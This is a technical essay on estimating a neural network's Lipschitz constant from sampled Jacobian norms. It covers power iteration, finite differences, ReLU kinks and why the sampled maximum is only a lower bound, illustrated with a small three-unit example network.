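# Estimating a neural network's Lipschitz constant from sampled Jacobians

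## The Lipschitz constant and the Jacobian

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. A neural network is a function that takes a list of n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a list of m numbers, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. Its Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive the outputs are to the inputs in the worst case, and researchers use it to study robustness to tampered inputs and generalisation to new data. Computing the constant exactly is infeasible for large networks, so a common shortcut is to measure the network's steepness at many sampled inputs and report the largest value, which can be far below the true constant.

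In the definition that Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use, the Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y in the domain, the set of allowed inputs. The double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Equivalently, L is the supremum of the ratio ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs. A supremum is a least upper bound, and it need not be a value that any pair attains. The sine function on the real line has L = 1, for example: pairs of points close to zero have ratios as near to 1 as one likes, but no pair reaches 1.

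### The Jacobian and its largest singular value

A function of one variable has a single derivative at each point, while a function with n inputs and m outputs has m × n partial derivatives. Each partial derivative is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes and the other inputs stay fixed. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of these partial derivatives at x, with a row for each output and a column for each input. When the input changes from x by a small step v, the output changes by approximately J(x)v.

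The length of J(x)v depends on both the direction and the length of v. The Jacobian norm, ‖J(x)‖, is the greatest length J(x)v can have when v is a unit step. It equals the largest singular value of J(x). (A matrix turns the unit sphere of possible steps into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes.) Suppose a function has outputs 3x₁ and 4x₁ + 5x₂. A unit step in x₁ alone changes the outputs by (3, 4), and a unit step in x₂ alone changes them by (0, 5). Both changes have length 5. But a unit step that increases x₁ and x₂ equally changes the outputs by (3, 9)/√2, which has length √45, or about 6.71. This is the Jacobian norm, so testing the inputs one at a time would underestimate it.

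This function is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere and L is 6.71. Scaman and Virmaux note that the Lipschitz constant of any map of the form Mx + b is the largest singular value of M. For a nonlinear function, the Jacobian norm can vary from point to point, so we need an argument that connects these local values to the Lipschitz constant, which is defined by pairs of points that may be far apart.

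### Why L equals the supremum of the Jacobian norm

Suppose f is smooth and M is the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over the domain. Pick any two inputs x and y and walk from one to the other in a straight line, so that at time t, running from 0 to 1, the position is x + t(y − x). The output then changes at the rate J(x + t(y − x))(y − x). Adding up these changes gives

f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(y − x)) (y − x) dt.

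The integrand has norm at most M‖y − x‖, and the norm of an integral is at most the integral of the norm. Hence ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ M‖y − x‖ for every pair x, y, so L ≤ M. The opposite inequality follows from the definition of the derivative. For a step from a point z in the direction that J(z) stretches most, the ratio of output change to input change approaches ‖J(z)‖ as the step shrinks. L is at least as large as each of these ratios, so L ≥ ‖J(z)‖ for every z. This gives L ≥ M, and therefore L = M.

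The walk has to stay inside the domain, because M bounds the Jacobian norm only there. A convex domain guarantees this, since it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The whole input space, a ball and a box are all convex. On a domain with a hole, the identity can fail. For example, suppose the domain is the plane with a disc of radius 1 removed, and let f(x) be the length of the shortest path to x from the leftmost point of the disc's edge, going around the disc where necessary. f increases at rate 1 along such a path and no faster in any direction, so the Jacobian norm is 1 wherever f has a derivative. At the rightmost point of the edge, f equals π, half the circumference, but the straight-line distance from the start is 2, so the ratio is π/2, about 1.57.

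Heinonen's *Lectures on Lipschitz Analysis* gives the general rule. Suppose every two points in the domain can be joined by a curve that stays inside it and is at most C times as long as the straight line between them. Then C times a bound on local stretching is a bound for all pairs of points. For the plane without the disc, C is π/2, so no map on that domain can have a larger ratio of L to the local bound than the example does. Where no finite C exists, L can be infinite even if local stretching is bounded. Heinonen's example is the plane cut along a half-line from the origin, with a map that halves every point's angle. The map stretches nothing locally, but it sends two points facing each other across the cut, however close together, to opposite sides of the origin.

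Papers do not always state the convexity condition. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) states the identity for any open domain. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof needs convexity to integrate along the segment. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes the condition and says that a network's domain can be assumed convex. That assumption is reasonable for the whole input space or a box of pixel values, but much less so for the region where real data lie.

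### ReLU networks

Many networks are not smooth because they alternate linear layers with the function relu(x) = max(0, x), which has slope 0 for x < 0, slope 1 for x > 0 and a kink at x = 0. Such a network is piecewise linear. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), citing Hanin and Rolnick, notes that the network's domain splits into regions, and the Jacobian is constant within each one. The Jacobian may not exist on the boundaries between regions.

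Despite these boundaries, on an open convex domain L is the supremum of the Jacobian norm over the points where f is differentiable. By Rademacher's theorem, which Heinonen proves, a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Integrating the derivative along a line still recovers the change in the function, provided the line meets the kinks only at isolated points. If a segment runs along a kink, it can be shifted sideways by a tiny amount. The kinks of a ReLU network lie on finitely many flat pieces, so almost every parallel segment meets them only at isolated points, and because f is continuous, the shift barely changes the ratio of output change to input distance between the endpoints. Jordan and Dimakis prove this identity for non-smooth functions with several outputs, and Nazarov and colleagues give a version that covers nearly all networks in practical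 use.

For a ReLU network, L is the largest of finitely many matrix norms, one for each region. This maximum is hard to compute because there can be many regions and it is hard to find which combinations of active units can occur. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Jordan and Dimakis show that for two other common norms, even a rough approximation is hard. Under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

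A network small enough to solve by hand is therefore useful to have around. The three-unit network takes one input x between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = relu(x) + 49 relu(x − a) − 49 relu(x − a − 0.001),

where a is a fixed number between 0 and 0.999. With a single input and a single output, the Jacobian is just the slope and its norm is the slope's absolute value. Below a, only the first unit is active and the slope is 1. Between a and a + 0.001 the second unit adds 49, which makes 50. Beyond a + 0.001 the third unit cancels the second and the slope returns to 1. The domain is convex, so L = 50, although the slope is 1 on 99.9% of it.

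If the domain has a gap, the Lipschitz constant can be larger than the slope at every point where f has a derivative. If we remove the open interval from a to a + 0.001 from the same network's domain, the slope is 1 wherever f still has a derivative. But the endpoints of the gap are still in the domain. They are 0.001 apart and their outputs differ by 0.05, so the Lipschitz constant is still 50.

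### Which domain, and which norm

The Lipschitz constant L depends on the set of inputs considered. The function x² has L = 2 on the interval from 0 to 1, L = 20 on the interval from 0 to 10, and no finite constant on the whole line. A global Lipschitz constant covers every possible input, while a local one covers a limited region, such as a ball around one image. With a = 0.4, the three-unit network has a local constant of 1 over the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 and 50 over any interval that overlaps the steep stretch.

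Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, use a third quantity, the effective Lipschitz constant, which is the supremum of the Jacobian norm over the data's support (the region where the data distribution puts its inputs) and its neighbourhood. The motivation is that a network's behaviour on static may not matter if its inputs will always be photographs. The effective constant can never exceed the global one and may be much smaller. It is also harder to specify, because nobody knows exactly where photographs lie or how wide the neighbourhood should be. The data region may also have gaps, in which case the supremum of the Jacobian norm over it need not bound the ratio for two inputs on opposite sides of a gap. The three-unit network with its steep stretch deleted is an example.

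The choice of norm can matter just as much. For a function that adds up the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, L is √784 = 28 if distance between images is Euclidean. If distance means the largest change in any one pixel, L is 784, because all the pixels can change at once. If it means the sum of the absolute changes, L is 1. Jordan and Dimakis therefore include the input norm, the output norm and the domain in their notation for the constant, and Luo and colleagues also define it for separate input and output norms. Units have a similar effect. A network that reads pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 has a constant 255 times as large as the equivalent network that reads them from 0 to 255. From here on, distances are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

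### The estimator

The identity gives a way to estimate L, which is to draw N inputs from the domain, compute the Jacobian norm at each, and report the largest value, the sampled maximum. Nazarov and colleagues give this as their baseline algorithm, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. Khromov and Singh use inputs from the training set instead. If the Jacobians are exact, the sampled maximum cannot exceed L, because L is the supremum of the Jacobian norm over the whole domain.

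One could also estimate the constant directly from its definition, by sampling pairs of inputs and taking the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. Khromov and Singh considered and rejected this method because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs and the estimates were worse. Worse estimates are to be expected, because the ratio for a distant pair reflects the average steepness along the segment between them, which dilutes any short steep stretch. In the three-unit network, the inputs 0 and 1 give a ratio of 1.049, even though the segment between them includes the stretch with slope 50.

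Abduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, first state the identity with its supremum but then omit it, writing that L equals the largest singular value of the Jacobian without saying at which input. That is correct for a linear map, but for the three-unit network it would give 1 at almost every input.

### What an error in L does to a robustness claim

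Underestimating the Lipschitz constant is most harmful in robustness guarantees for classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. Let g be the predicted class's score minus some rival's score, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. Moving the input x by a distance r can lower g by at most L × r, so the predicted class stays ahead of that rival as long as r is less than g(x)/L. With two classes, this radius is the margin divided by L, and the prediction cannot change within it. With more classes, the prediction cannot change within the smallest such radius over all the rivals. If L is only a local constant for a ball around x, the guarantee holds only inside that ball.

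Abuduweili and Liu give a version that uses L, the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector, and divides the margin by √2 × L to get the radius. The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount.

The radius is the margin divided by L, so overestimating L only shrinks the radius, while underestimating it can make the guarantee false. A guarantee therefore needs an upper bound on L, such as one computed from the network's weights. Suppose a two-class classifier has the score difference f(x) − 0.425, where f is the three-unit network with a = 0.4. The prediction flips at x = 0.4005, in the middle of the steep stretch. At x = 0.411 the margin is 0.035. Sampling only points with slope 1 would give an estimate of L = 1 and a guarantee that no change smaller than 0.035 can alter the prediction, but a change of just over 0.0105 does.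 Dividing by the true constant, 50, gives a radius of 0.0007, which is correct but fifteen times smaller than the actual distance to the flip.

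## Computing the Jacobian norm at one input, and the numerical errors

The sampled maximum is a lower bound on L only if none of the computed Jacobian norms is too high, which depends on how they are computed. With automatic differentiation, one can build the whole Jacobian and find its largest singular value, which is accurate to rounding error except at the kinks of a ReLU network. One can also repeatedly multiply vectors by the Jacobian without building it, which underestimates the norm. Without automatic differentiation, one can estimate the derivatives from the network's outputs at nearby inputs, but the resulting norm can be too high or too low.

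### The full Jacobian

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule in turn to each simple operation in the program that evaluates a network. Its forward mode takes an input direction v and returns the Jacobian-vector product Jv, the rate at which the outputs change along v. Its reverse mode, which is the backpropagation used to train networks, takes a vector u of weights on the outputs and returns the vector-Jacobian product Jᵀu, the gradient of the weighted sum of outputs. Either product takes a small multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the network once.

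A reverse pass with weight 1 on a single output gives one row of the Jacobian, and a forward pass along a single input gives one column. The whole matrix takes m reverse passes or n forward passes, whichever is fewer, and a singular value decomposition then gives the norm. For a classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes, this means ten reverse passes and a 10 × 784 matrix, which a laptop can decompose almost instantly. A function with one output, such as the score difference g in the robustness guarantee above, has a Jacobian with a single row, so one reverse pass is enough and the norm is the row's Euclidean length.

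The computation takes a lot of time and memory when m and n are both large. According to Luo and colleagues, the number of operations in an exact decomposition grows as the cube of the matrix's side. A 50,000 × 50,000 matrix in single precision takes 10 GB, which fits on a large graphics card, but filling it takes 50,000 passes through the network for a single input, and decomposing it then takes more than 10¹⁴ operations. *Conditioning Matters* (2026), a study of image editing with diffusion models, needs the norm of a square Jacobian with a side in the tens of thousands, and exaggerates slightly in calling the matrix impossible to form or store. Processing several inputs at once multiplies the memory. In *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020), the Jacobians of a convolutional network at just ten inputs took up 16 GB.

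### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the largest singular value from products alone. In the form that *Conditioning Matters* uses, it runs as follows:

1. Draw a random vector u and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute v = Ju with forward mode.
3. Compute w = Jᵀv with reverse mode.
4. Replace u by w/‖w‖ and go back to step 2.
5. After M rounds, report ‖Ju‖.

M rounds of power iteration take 2M + 1 products, whatever the size of the matrix. Ten rounds take 21 products, which is far fewer than 50,000 but more than the ten that give the whole Jacobian of the ten-class classifier. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), which proposed power iteration on a whole network's Jacobian as a training penalty, points out that software with only reverse mode can still compute the forward products. Jᵀu is linear in u, so differentiating the inner product (Jᵀu)·v with respect to u gives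 Jv.

To see why the method works, let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of J. Each has its own input direction, and these directions are perpendicular to each other. Let cᵢ be the component of the starting vector along the i-th direction. A round multiplies that component by σᵢ² and then rescales the whole vector, so the direction with the largest singular value gradually takes over. After M rounds the reported value s satisfies

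s² = Σ cᵢ² σᵢ^(4M+2) / Σ cᵢ² σᵢ^(4M).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the σᵢ², so it cannot exceed σ₁². In exact arithmetic, the power iteration estimate s is therefore at most σ₁ for every starting vector and every number of rounds, and the maximum of these estimates over the sampled inputs is still a lower bound on L. In floating-point arithmetic, s can exceed σ₁, but only by about the rounding error of the last product.

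The gap between s and σ₁ depends on how many other singular values are close to σ₁. Suppose one other singular value is 0.9σ₁, and the starting vector has equal components along both directions. After ten rounds, the smaller value's weight in the average is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, times that of σ₁, and s is 99.9% of σ₁. If 1,000 singular values are at 0.9σ₁ instead, their combined weight after ten rounds is about 15 times that of σ₁, and s is only 91% of σ₁. Twenty rounds bring s to 98% of σ₁, and thirty to 99.97%.

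Checking for convergence does not reliably catch this underestimate. In the example with 1,000 rivals, s is 90.04% of σ₁ after three rounds and 90.06% after four. A rule that stops once the estimate changes by less than 0.1% would stop there, almost exactly at the rivals' value. Exact ties for the largest singular value are harmless, because the average still converges to σ₁² even though the direction is undetermined. Luo and colleagues assume a single dominant singular value and give an error proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)^M for M rounds. For one rival at 0.9 and ten rounds, that factor is 0.35 while the actual error is 0.0014, so the formula greatly overstates the error in this case. It also doesn't show how the error depends on the number of rivals, which is absorbed into the constant of proportionality.

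The general theory has the same dependence on dimension. A random starting vector in n dimensions has only about 1/√n of its length along the top direction, and that component takes time to grow. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) states that getting within a constant factor of the norm takes roughly log n rounds. *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) gives a finer result that uses the relative gap γ between the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix the method multiplies by, which here is JᵀJ. There may be no progress for the first log(2n)/(2γ) rounds, and after that the error shrinks exponentially. With 1,000 other singular values at 0.9, the eigenvalues are in the ratio 1 to 0.81, so γ = 0.19 and the formula gives 20 rounds, in line with the example. The Lanczos method converges faster because it combines the vectors from all the rounds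 instead of keeping only the last. But according to *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method* (2020), it also needs on the order of log n rounds before it can guarantee anything useful for every matrix.

Published estimates often use fewer rounds than this. *Conditioning Matters* uses three. Even the guarantee in *Randomized matrix computations* that does not require a gap shows no progress for about the first log √(2n) rounds, which is about six for n = 50,000. These guarantees are for the worst matrix, and the iteration may converge much faster on a particular Jacobian. But three rounds can be too few even for an unexceptional matrix. If 10,000 other singular values are each half the largest, three rounds starting with equal weight on every singular vector return 68% of the norm, while ten rounds return essentially all of it. *Model-Aware Regularization* also uses three rounds and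 finds almost identical values when it checks the result against power iteration on an explicitly computed Jacobian. Since the comparison run also stops after three rounds, this confirms that the products are right but does not show how far three rounds fall short of the norm.

*Conditioning Matters* lowers its estimate further by computing the norm only at every second step of the editing process and reporting the 95th percentile of the results instead of the maximum. The percentile is meant to exclude rare numerical spikes. Any percentile of lower bounds on L is also a lower bound on L. But only rounding can make power iteration greatly overestimate the norm, so a spike may well be a place where the network really is steep. In the three-unit network, every input with slope 50 would look like a rare spike. Recomputing the norm at a spike in double precision would show whether rounding caused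 it.

Because power iteration can only underestimate the norm, an estimate above a threshold is stronger evidence than one below it. *FlowADMM* (2026), a paper on denoising with flow models, has a convergence proof that needs a Lipschitz condition, which corresponds to estimates below 1. Its power-iteration estimates have long tails, with clear spikes above 1. Those spikes are good evidence that the condition fails. The many values below 1 are weaker evidence that it holds elsewhere, since too few rounds of iteration could also have produced them. The paper calls these experiments heuristics and does not claim to compute a global constant.

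The same products also give an upper bound on the norm at an input that holds with high probability. *On the Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm* (2025) reviews several ways to compute one. A simple version starts from a vector with independent standard normal entries. Its component along the top direction is then also standard normal, and has size at least 0.01 with probability 99.2%. Let R be the length of the final product computed without rescaling. With that probability, R is at least 0.01 × σ₁^(2M+1), so σ₁ is at most the (2M+1)-th root of 100R. In the example with 1,000 rivals, if every component of the starting vector is 1, ten rounds give lower and upper bounds of 0.91 and 1.32 times the true norm. These bounds control the error at one input only, and give no upper bound on L.

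### Finite differences

Finite differences need only the network's outputs, so they work on a system that one can run but not differentiate. They are also convenient when the derivative would have to pass through other software: *Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026) uses power iteration for a network but central differences, with h = 0.001, for the map that a differential-equation solver computes from it. The central difference for column j of the Jacobian is

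(f(x + h eⱼ) − f(x − h eⱼ)) / 2h,

where eⱼ is a unit step in input j. All n columns take 2n evaluations, or 1,568 for the 784-pixel classifier, against ten reverse passes for the exact matrix. Forward differences use f(x + h eⱼ) − f(x), divided by h, and take n + 1 evaluations, but they are less accurate on smooth functions.

The step h creates two opposing errors. For a smooth function of one variable, Taylor's theorem gives

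f(x ± h) = f(x) ± h f′(x) + (h²/2) f″(x) ± (h³/6) f‴(x) + …

Subtracting one expansion from the other cancels the terms in f and f″. Dividing by 2h then leaves f′(x) plus a truncation error of about h² f‴(x)/6, which shrinks with h. The rounding error grows instead. A computer stores each output with a relative error of about ε, the machine precision, which is the gap between 1 and the next larger number it can represent. The difference of two outputs can then be wrong by about 2ε|f|, and dividing by 2h turns this into ε|f|/h. The total error is roughly

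ε|f|/h + h²|f‴|/6.

Setting the error's derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best step, h = (3ε|f|/|f‴|)^(1/3). *Computational Number Theory in Relation with L-Functions* (2018) gives the same formula. At that step the error is h²|f‴|/2. The table takes |f| and |f‴| to be 1.

| Format | Machine precision | Best h | Error at best h | Error at h = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0071 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, almost all rounding |
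| Double | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, almost all truncation |

So h = 0.001 is too small for single precision and too large for double, but for a function this gentle either error is harmless. Both rounding and truncation errors can be larger for networks. Rounding errors build up over a long calculation, and according to *On the efficient computation of high-order derivatives for implicitly defined functions* (2009), they can be several orders of magnitude above machine precision in complicated calculations. If a deep network's outputs are accurate only to 10⁻⁵, the error in the derivative at h = 0.001 is about 0.01, and the best step grows to 0.03. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), which counts trained networks as noisy functions, gives the corresponding rule that the best step grows with the cube root of the noise. Truncation error is larger when the function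 is steep. For tanh(wx), whose slope at 0 is w, it is about (wh)²/3 of the slope. With w = 50 this is 0.08% at h = 0.001 and about 8% at h = 0.01.

It is therefore better to choose the step by experiment on the network in question. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) automates the choice with a bisection search for a step that balances the two errors. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), which applies finite differences to language models, gives the same advice after testing the method in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a machine precision of only about 0.008. It found a range of workable steps even at that precision, and settled on 10⁻⁴. But its test compared only the direction of the estimated vector with the direction from automatic differentiation. That test would not be enough for a Lipschitz estimate, which depends on the vector's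 length.

### Finite differences on a ReLU network

Within one linear region of a ReLU network, f‴ is zero, so the formula gives a truncation error of zero. The error comes from steps that cross into other regions, where a central difference gives the average slope between the two outer points. For example, suppose the three-unit network has a = 0.4 and we estimate the slope at the middle of the steep stretch with h = 0.01. Between the two points, which are 0.02 apart, the output rises by 0.05 over the steep stretch and by 0.019 over the rest. The estimate is therefore 0.069/0.02 = 3.45, but the true slope is 50.

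A wide step does have one advantage, which is that it reacts to the steep stretch from further away:

| Step h | Estimate at the middle of the steep stretch | Share of inputs with an estimate above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.45 | 2.1% |
| 0.001 | 25.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 0.12% |
| Exact derivative | 50 | 0.1% |

With h = 0.01, about twenty times as many inputs reveal the steep stretch as with exact derivatives, though the estimated slope is much lower. An average slope of 3.45 means that the slope is at least 3.45 somewhere between the two points, and that at least one half of the interval has an average that high. Repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the steeper half raises the estimate to 50 after six halvings. This is easy when the input is one-dimensional, but in higher dimensions a step along one coordinate can pass close to a steep region without touching it.

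### When finite differences exceed L

Finite differences can overestimate L, even though they average the derivative over each step. But along a single direction, given by a unit vector v, the ratio ‖f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)‖ / 2h is one of the ratios in the definition of L if both points lie in the domain, so in exact arithmetic it cannot exceed L, whatever the step size h. If the domain is a box of pixel values, a step beyond the edge measures the network's steepness outside it.

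A Jacobian assembled column by column from finite differences can have a norm larger than the Lipschitz constant L, because each column is computed from a different pair of points. Each column has length at most L, but together they need not form the function's Jacobian at any point. Consider f(x) = max(x₁, …, x_d), with d at least 2. Changing the inputs by a vector of length r changes no coordinate by more than r, so the maximum changes by at most r, and L = 1. At the origin, raising any one coordinate by h raises the maximum by h, so forward differences give the gradient (1, 1, …, 1), which has norm √d. With 784 inputs, the estimate is 28 times the Lipschitz constant. No function can give an overestimate by a factor larger than √d, because a matrix with d columns of length at most L has norm at most √d × L.

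The origin is a kink, but the overshoot also occurs at inputs near a kink. If the second input is below the first by some δ smaller than h, the forward differences are 1 and 1 − δ/h, and their norm is still above 1. The overshoot therefore affects a band around the kink, with a width set by h. Max pooling, a common layer in image networks, computes this function on small groups of values.

Central differences halve the error in this example, giving 1/2 for every coordinate and a norm of √d/2, which exceeds 1 once d is above 4. Other functions make them overshoot even in two dimensions. Suppose f is h at (h, 0), −h at (−h, 0), 0.414h at (0, h) and −0.414h at (0, −h). The central differences give the gradient (1, 0.414), of norm 1.08. To see that a function with L = 1 can take these values, check the pairs. The points (0, h) and (−h, 0) are √2 × h apart and their values differ by 1.414h, which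 is just allowed, and no other pair has a larger ratio than 1. One can then define f everywhere as the smallest, over the four points p, of f(p) + ‖x − p‖. Each of these four functions has Lipschitz constant 1, and so does their minimum. (The exact figure for 0.414 is √2 − 1.)

In two dimensions, the largest possible estimated norm for a single-output function with L = 1 is 1.08. The pairs of neighbouring points limit the sum of the two estimated derivatives' absolute values to √2, and neither absolute value can exceed 1. In three or more dimensions, the same construction with every estimated derivative equal to 1/√2 gives a norm of √(d/2), which is 19.8 for 784 inputs.

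On a smooth function, the overshoot disappears as h shrinks, until rounding error dominates. The overshoot can also be corrected for any function with two more evaluations. The correction takes the unit input direction v that the assembled matrix stretches most and computes ‖f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)‖ / 2h. This value cannot exceed L except through rounding, but it may be much too low. In the example of the maximum, it is 1/√d at the origin.

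Taking a maximum makes the effect of rounding errors worse. Suppose the true slope is 1 at every sampled input and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.01. A single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the largest of 1,000 estimates is on average about 3.2 standard deviations too high, at 1.032, and the largest of a million is about 4.9 too high, at 1.049. The sampled maximum therefore rises with the number of samples even though the true slope is always 1. Repeating the calculation at the input that gave the maximum, in higher precision or with a different step size, removes most of this error.

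Rounding can also turn a nonzero slope into exactly 0. In single precision, the sigmoid function returns exactly 1 for an input of 18, so automatic differentiation computes its slope as 0. This kind of saturation is one objection to CLEVER, a method that extrapolates from sampled gradient norms.

### Automatic differentiation at a ReLU kink

Automatic differentiation has no step to choose, but it can return a wrong derivative at a kink. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so software has to assign one. Jordan and Dimakis give an example in which this goes wrong:

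f(x) = 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) = x

f′(0) = 2 − relu′(0) − relu′(0) = 2, if relu′(0) = 0.

The function is the identity, with slope 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns a derivative of 2 at x = 0 because it sets relu′(0) to 0. Luo and colleagues write that PyTorch often uses 1, which would make the derivative 0. Both values are wrong, and a sampled maximum that included the value 2 would exceed the Lipschitz constant, L = 1, even without rounding error.

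The example works because two units have their kinks at the same point. The chain rule uses the slope assigned to each unit independently, although no nearby point has both units switched off. Jordan and Dimakis give a sufficient condition, called general position, that excludes such coincidences. In a network with d inputs, for every set of k units, the points where all k are at their kinks must form a finite union of flat pieces of dimension d − k. With two inputs, for instance, one unit's kinks form line segments, two units' kinks meet only at isolated points, and three units' kinks never meet. With one input, no two units may share a kink, so the example violates the condition.

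For a network in general position, they prove that the chain rule returns a member of the generalised Jacobian for any choice of relu′(0) between 0 and 1. The generalised Jacobian consists of the limits of the Jacobians at nearby differentiable points and all weighted averages of those limits. The norm of an average is at most the largest norm among the matrices in it, so the norm of the returned matrix never exceeds L. The three-unit network is in general position because its kinks, at 0, a and a + 0.001, are distinct. At x = a, automatic differentiation returns 1 + 49 × relu′(0), which lies between the slopes on either side, 1 and 50.

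Jordan and Dimakis also prove that almost every ReLU network is in general position, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights. This is reassuring for weights drawn from a continuous distribution, but less so for networks with built-in structure. In a network without bias terms, every unit is at its kink when the input is zero. If the network has more units than input dimensions, general position fails there, and the zero input may be an ordinary member of the dataset, such as an all-black image.

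Limited precision also makes exact zeros more common than they would be with real numbers. Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, varied the slope assigned to ReLU at zero in several image networks. The choice considerably changed the output of backpropagation about half the time in 32-bit arithmetic and always in 16-bit, but the effect disappeared in double precision. This shows that sampled inputs can land on kinks in practice, though a changed output may still be valid, because several answers are valid at a genuine kink. For a Lipschitz estimate, a simple precaution is to recompute the largest norms in double precision at slightly shifted inputs.

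### A current case: networks that predict oscillations

Zheng and Layton (2026), in *Why Directly Learning Periodic Trajectories Can Fail*, use finite-difference Jacobians to check an assumption in a theorem. They train networks to predict the oscillations of biological models, including the Goodwin oscillator and a model of the circadian clock called GOLD95. The network's inputs are the biological model's parameters, which are constants such as reaction rates. Goodwin has eight and GOLD95 has fourteen. At sampled validation points, they estimate the Jacobian of the predicted trajectory with respect to these parameters, find its largest singular value at each point, and take the maximum. Since the parameters are the network's inputs and not its weights, this is the sampled maximum in the sense used here.

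The theorem concerns recordings that start c hours after a reference point in the cycle. Over a long delay, a slight difference in frequency between two oscillators becomes a large difference in phase. The correct output then changes very rapidly with the parameters, and Zheng and Layton prove that if the network's Lipschitz constant grows more slowly than c, its average error cannot fall below a certain floor as c grows. To check this condition, they divide the estimated constant by c. For Goodwin, the ratio falls from 1.17 at c = 100 to 0.0115 at c = 10,000. Multiplying these ratios by c gives estimates of 117 and 115, so the estimated constant barely changes while c grows a hundredfold. For GOLD95, the estimated constant rises from 177 to 322 while c grows a thousandfold.

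Finite differences are a reasonable choice because the Jacobian has so few columns that they take little compute. But forward-mode automatic differentiation would need only eight or fourteen passes and no step size. The paper leaves the step size to its code, though it can affect how the estimate scales with c. For example, the central difference of sin(kx) at 0 is sin(kh)/h, which can never exceed 1/h, however large the true slope k is. A fixed step therefore caps the estimate, and a capped estimate divided by c would fall as c grows even if the true constant grew in proportion to c. At h = 0.001, the cap for a single output between −1 and 1 is 1,000, well above the reported values, so it could explain a falling ratio only if the step were much larger.

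Even with exact derivatives, the estimate would be only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the theorem needs that constant to be small relative to c. The flat estimates make this assumption plausible, but they would be the same if the network had a narrow steep region between the validation points.

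## Why the sampled maximum is a lower bound, and what sample size buys

A steep region between the sampled inputs makes the sampled maximum too low, and if the Jacobians are exact, nothing can make it too high. Let S be the set of sampled inputs and D the domain. Every input in S is also in D, so

max over S of ‖J(x)‖ ≤ sup over D of ‖J(x)‖ ≤ L.

The left-hand inequality holds because the largest value over part of a set cannot exceed the least upper bound over the whole set. The right-hand inequality follows from the definition of the derivative and holds even if the domain has gaps. The bound holds whether the inputs come from random draws, a grid or a deliberate search for steep places. Adding inputs can raise the sampled maximum but never lower it. For networks with kinks, Nazarov and colleagues also require the matrix computed at each input to belong to the generalised Jacobian.

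On a convex domain, the sampled maximum also converges to L as N grows, if the sampling distribution gives every part of the domain a positive probability. In a ReLU network, let p be the probability that a random input lands in the steepest region. N independent samples all miss that region with probability (1 − p)^N, which tends to zero. Nazarov and colleagues make a similar argument for an adaptive sampler, which draws more inputs from where it has already found large norms but keeps some chance of drawing from the rest of the domain. However, we can't use this convergence to decide when to stop sampling, because the N required depends on p, which is unknown.

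### How large the shortfall can be

In the three-unit network, the slope is 50 on 0.1% of the domain and 1 elsewhere. A uniform random input misses the steep interval with probability 0.999, so 1,000 independent inputs all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The sampled maximum is therefore 1 in about 37% of runs and 50, the true value of L, in the rest. Its average over many runs is about 32.

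Narrowing the steep interval and raising its slope can make the error arbitrarily large. With a width of 10⁻⁶ and a slope of 50,000, the output still rises by only 0.05 across the interval, and the function stays within 0.05 of f(x) = x everywhere. L is now 50,000, but the maximum over 1,000 samples is 1 with probability 99.9%. For any N, all N samples will probably miss an interval much narrower than 1/N, however steep the function is there. Ian Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER uses a staircase-shaped function, where sampling misses the rises in a similar way.

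Therefore, no fixed safety factor can turn the sampled maximum into an upper bound for every network. Some estimators multiply the largest sampled slope by such a factor. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) avoids these estimators because they are provably unreliable.

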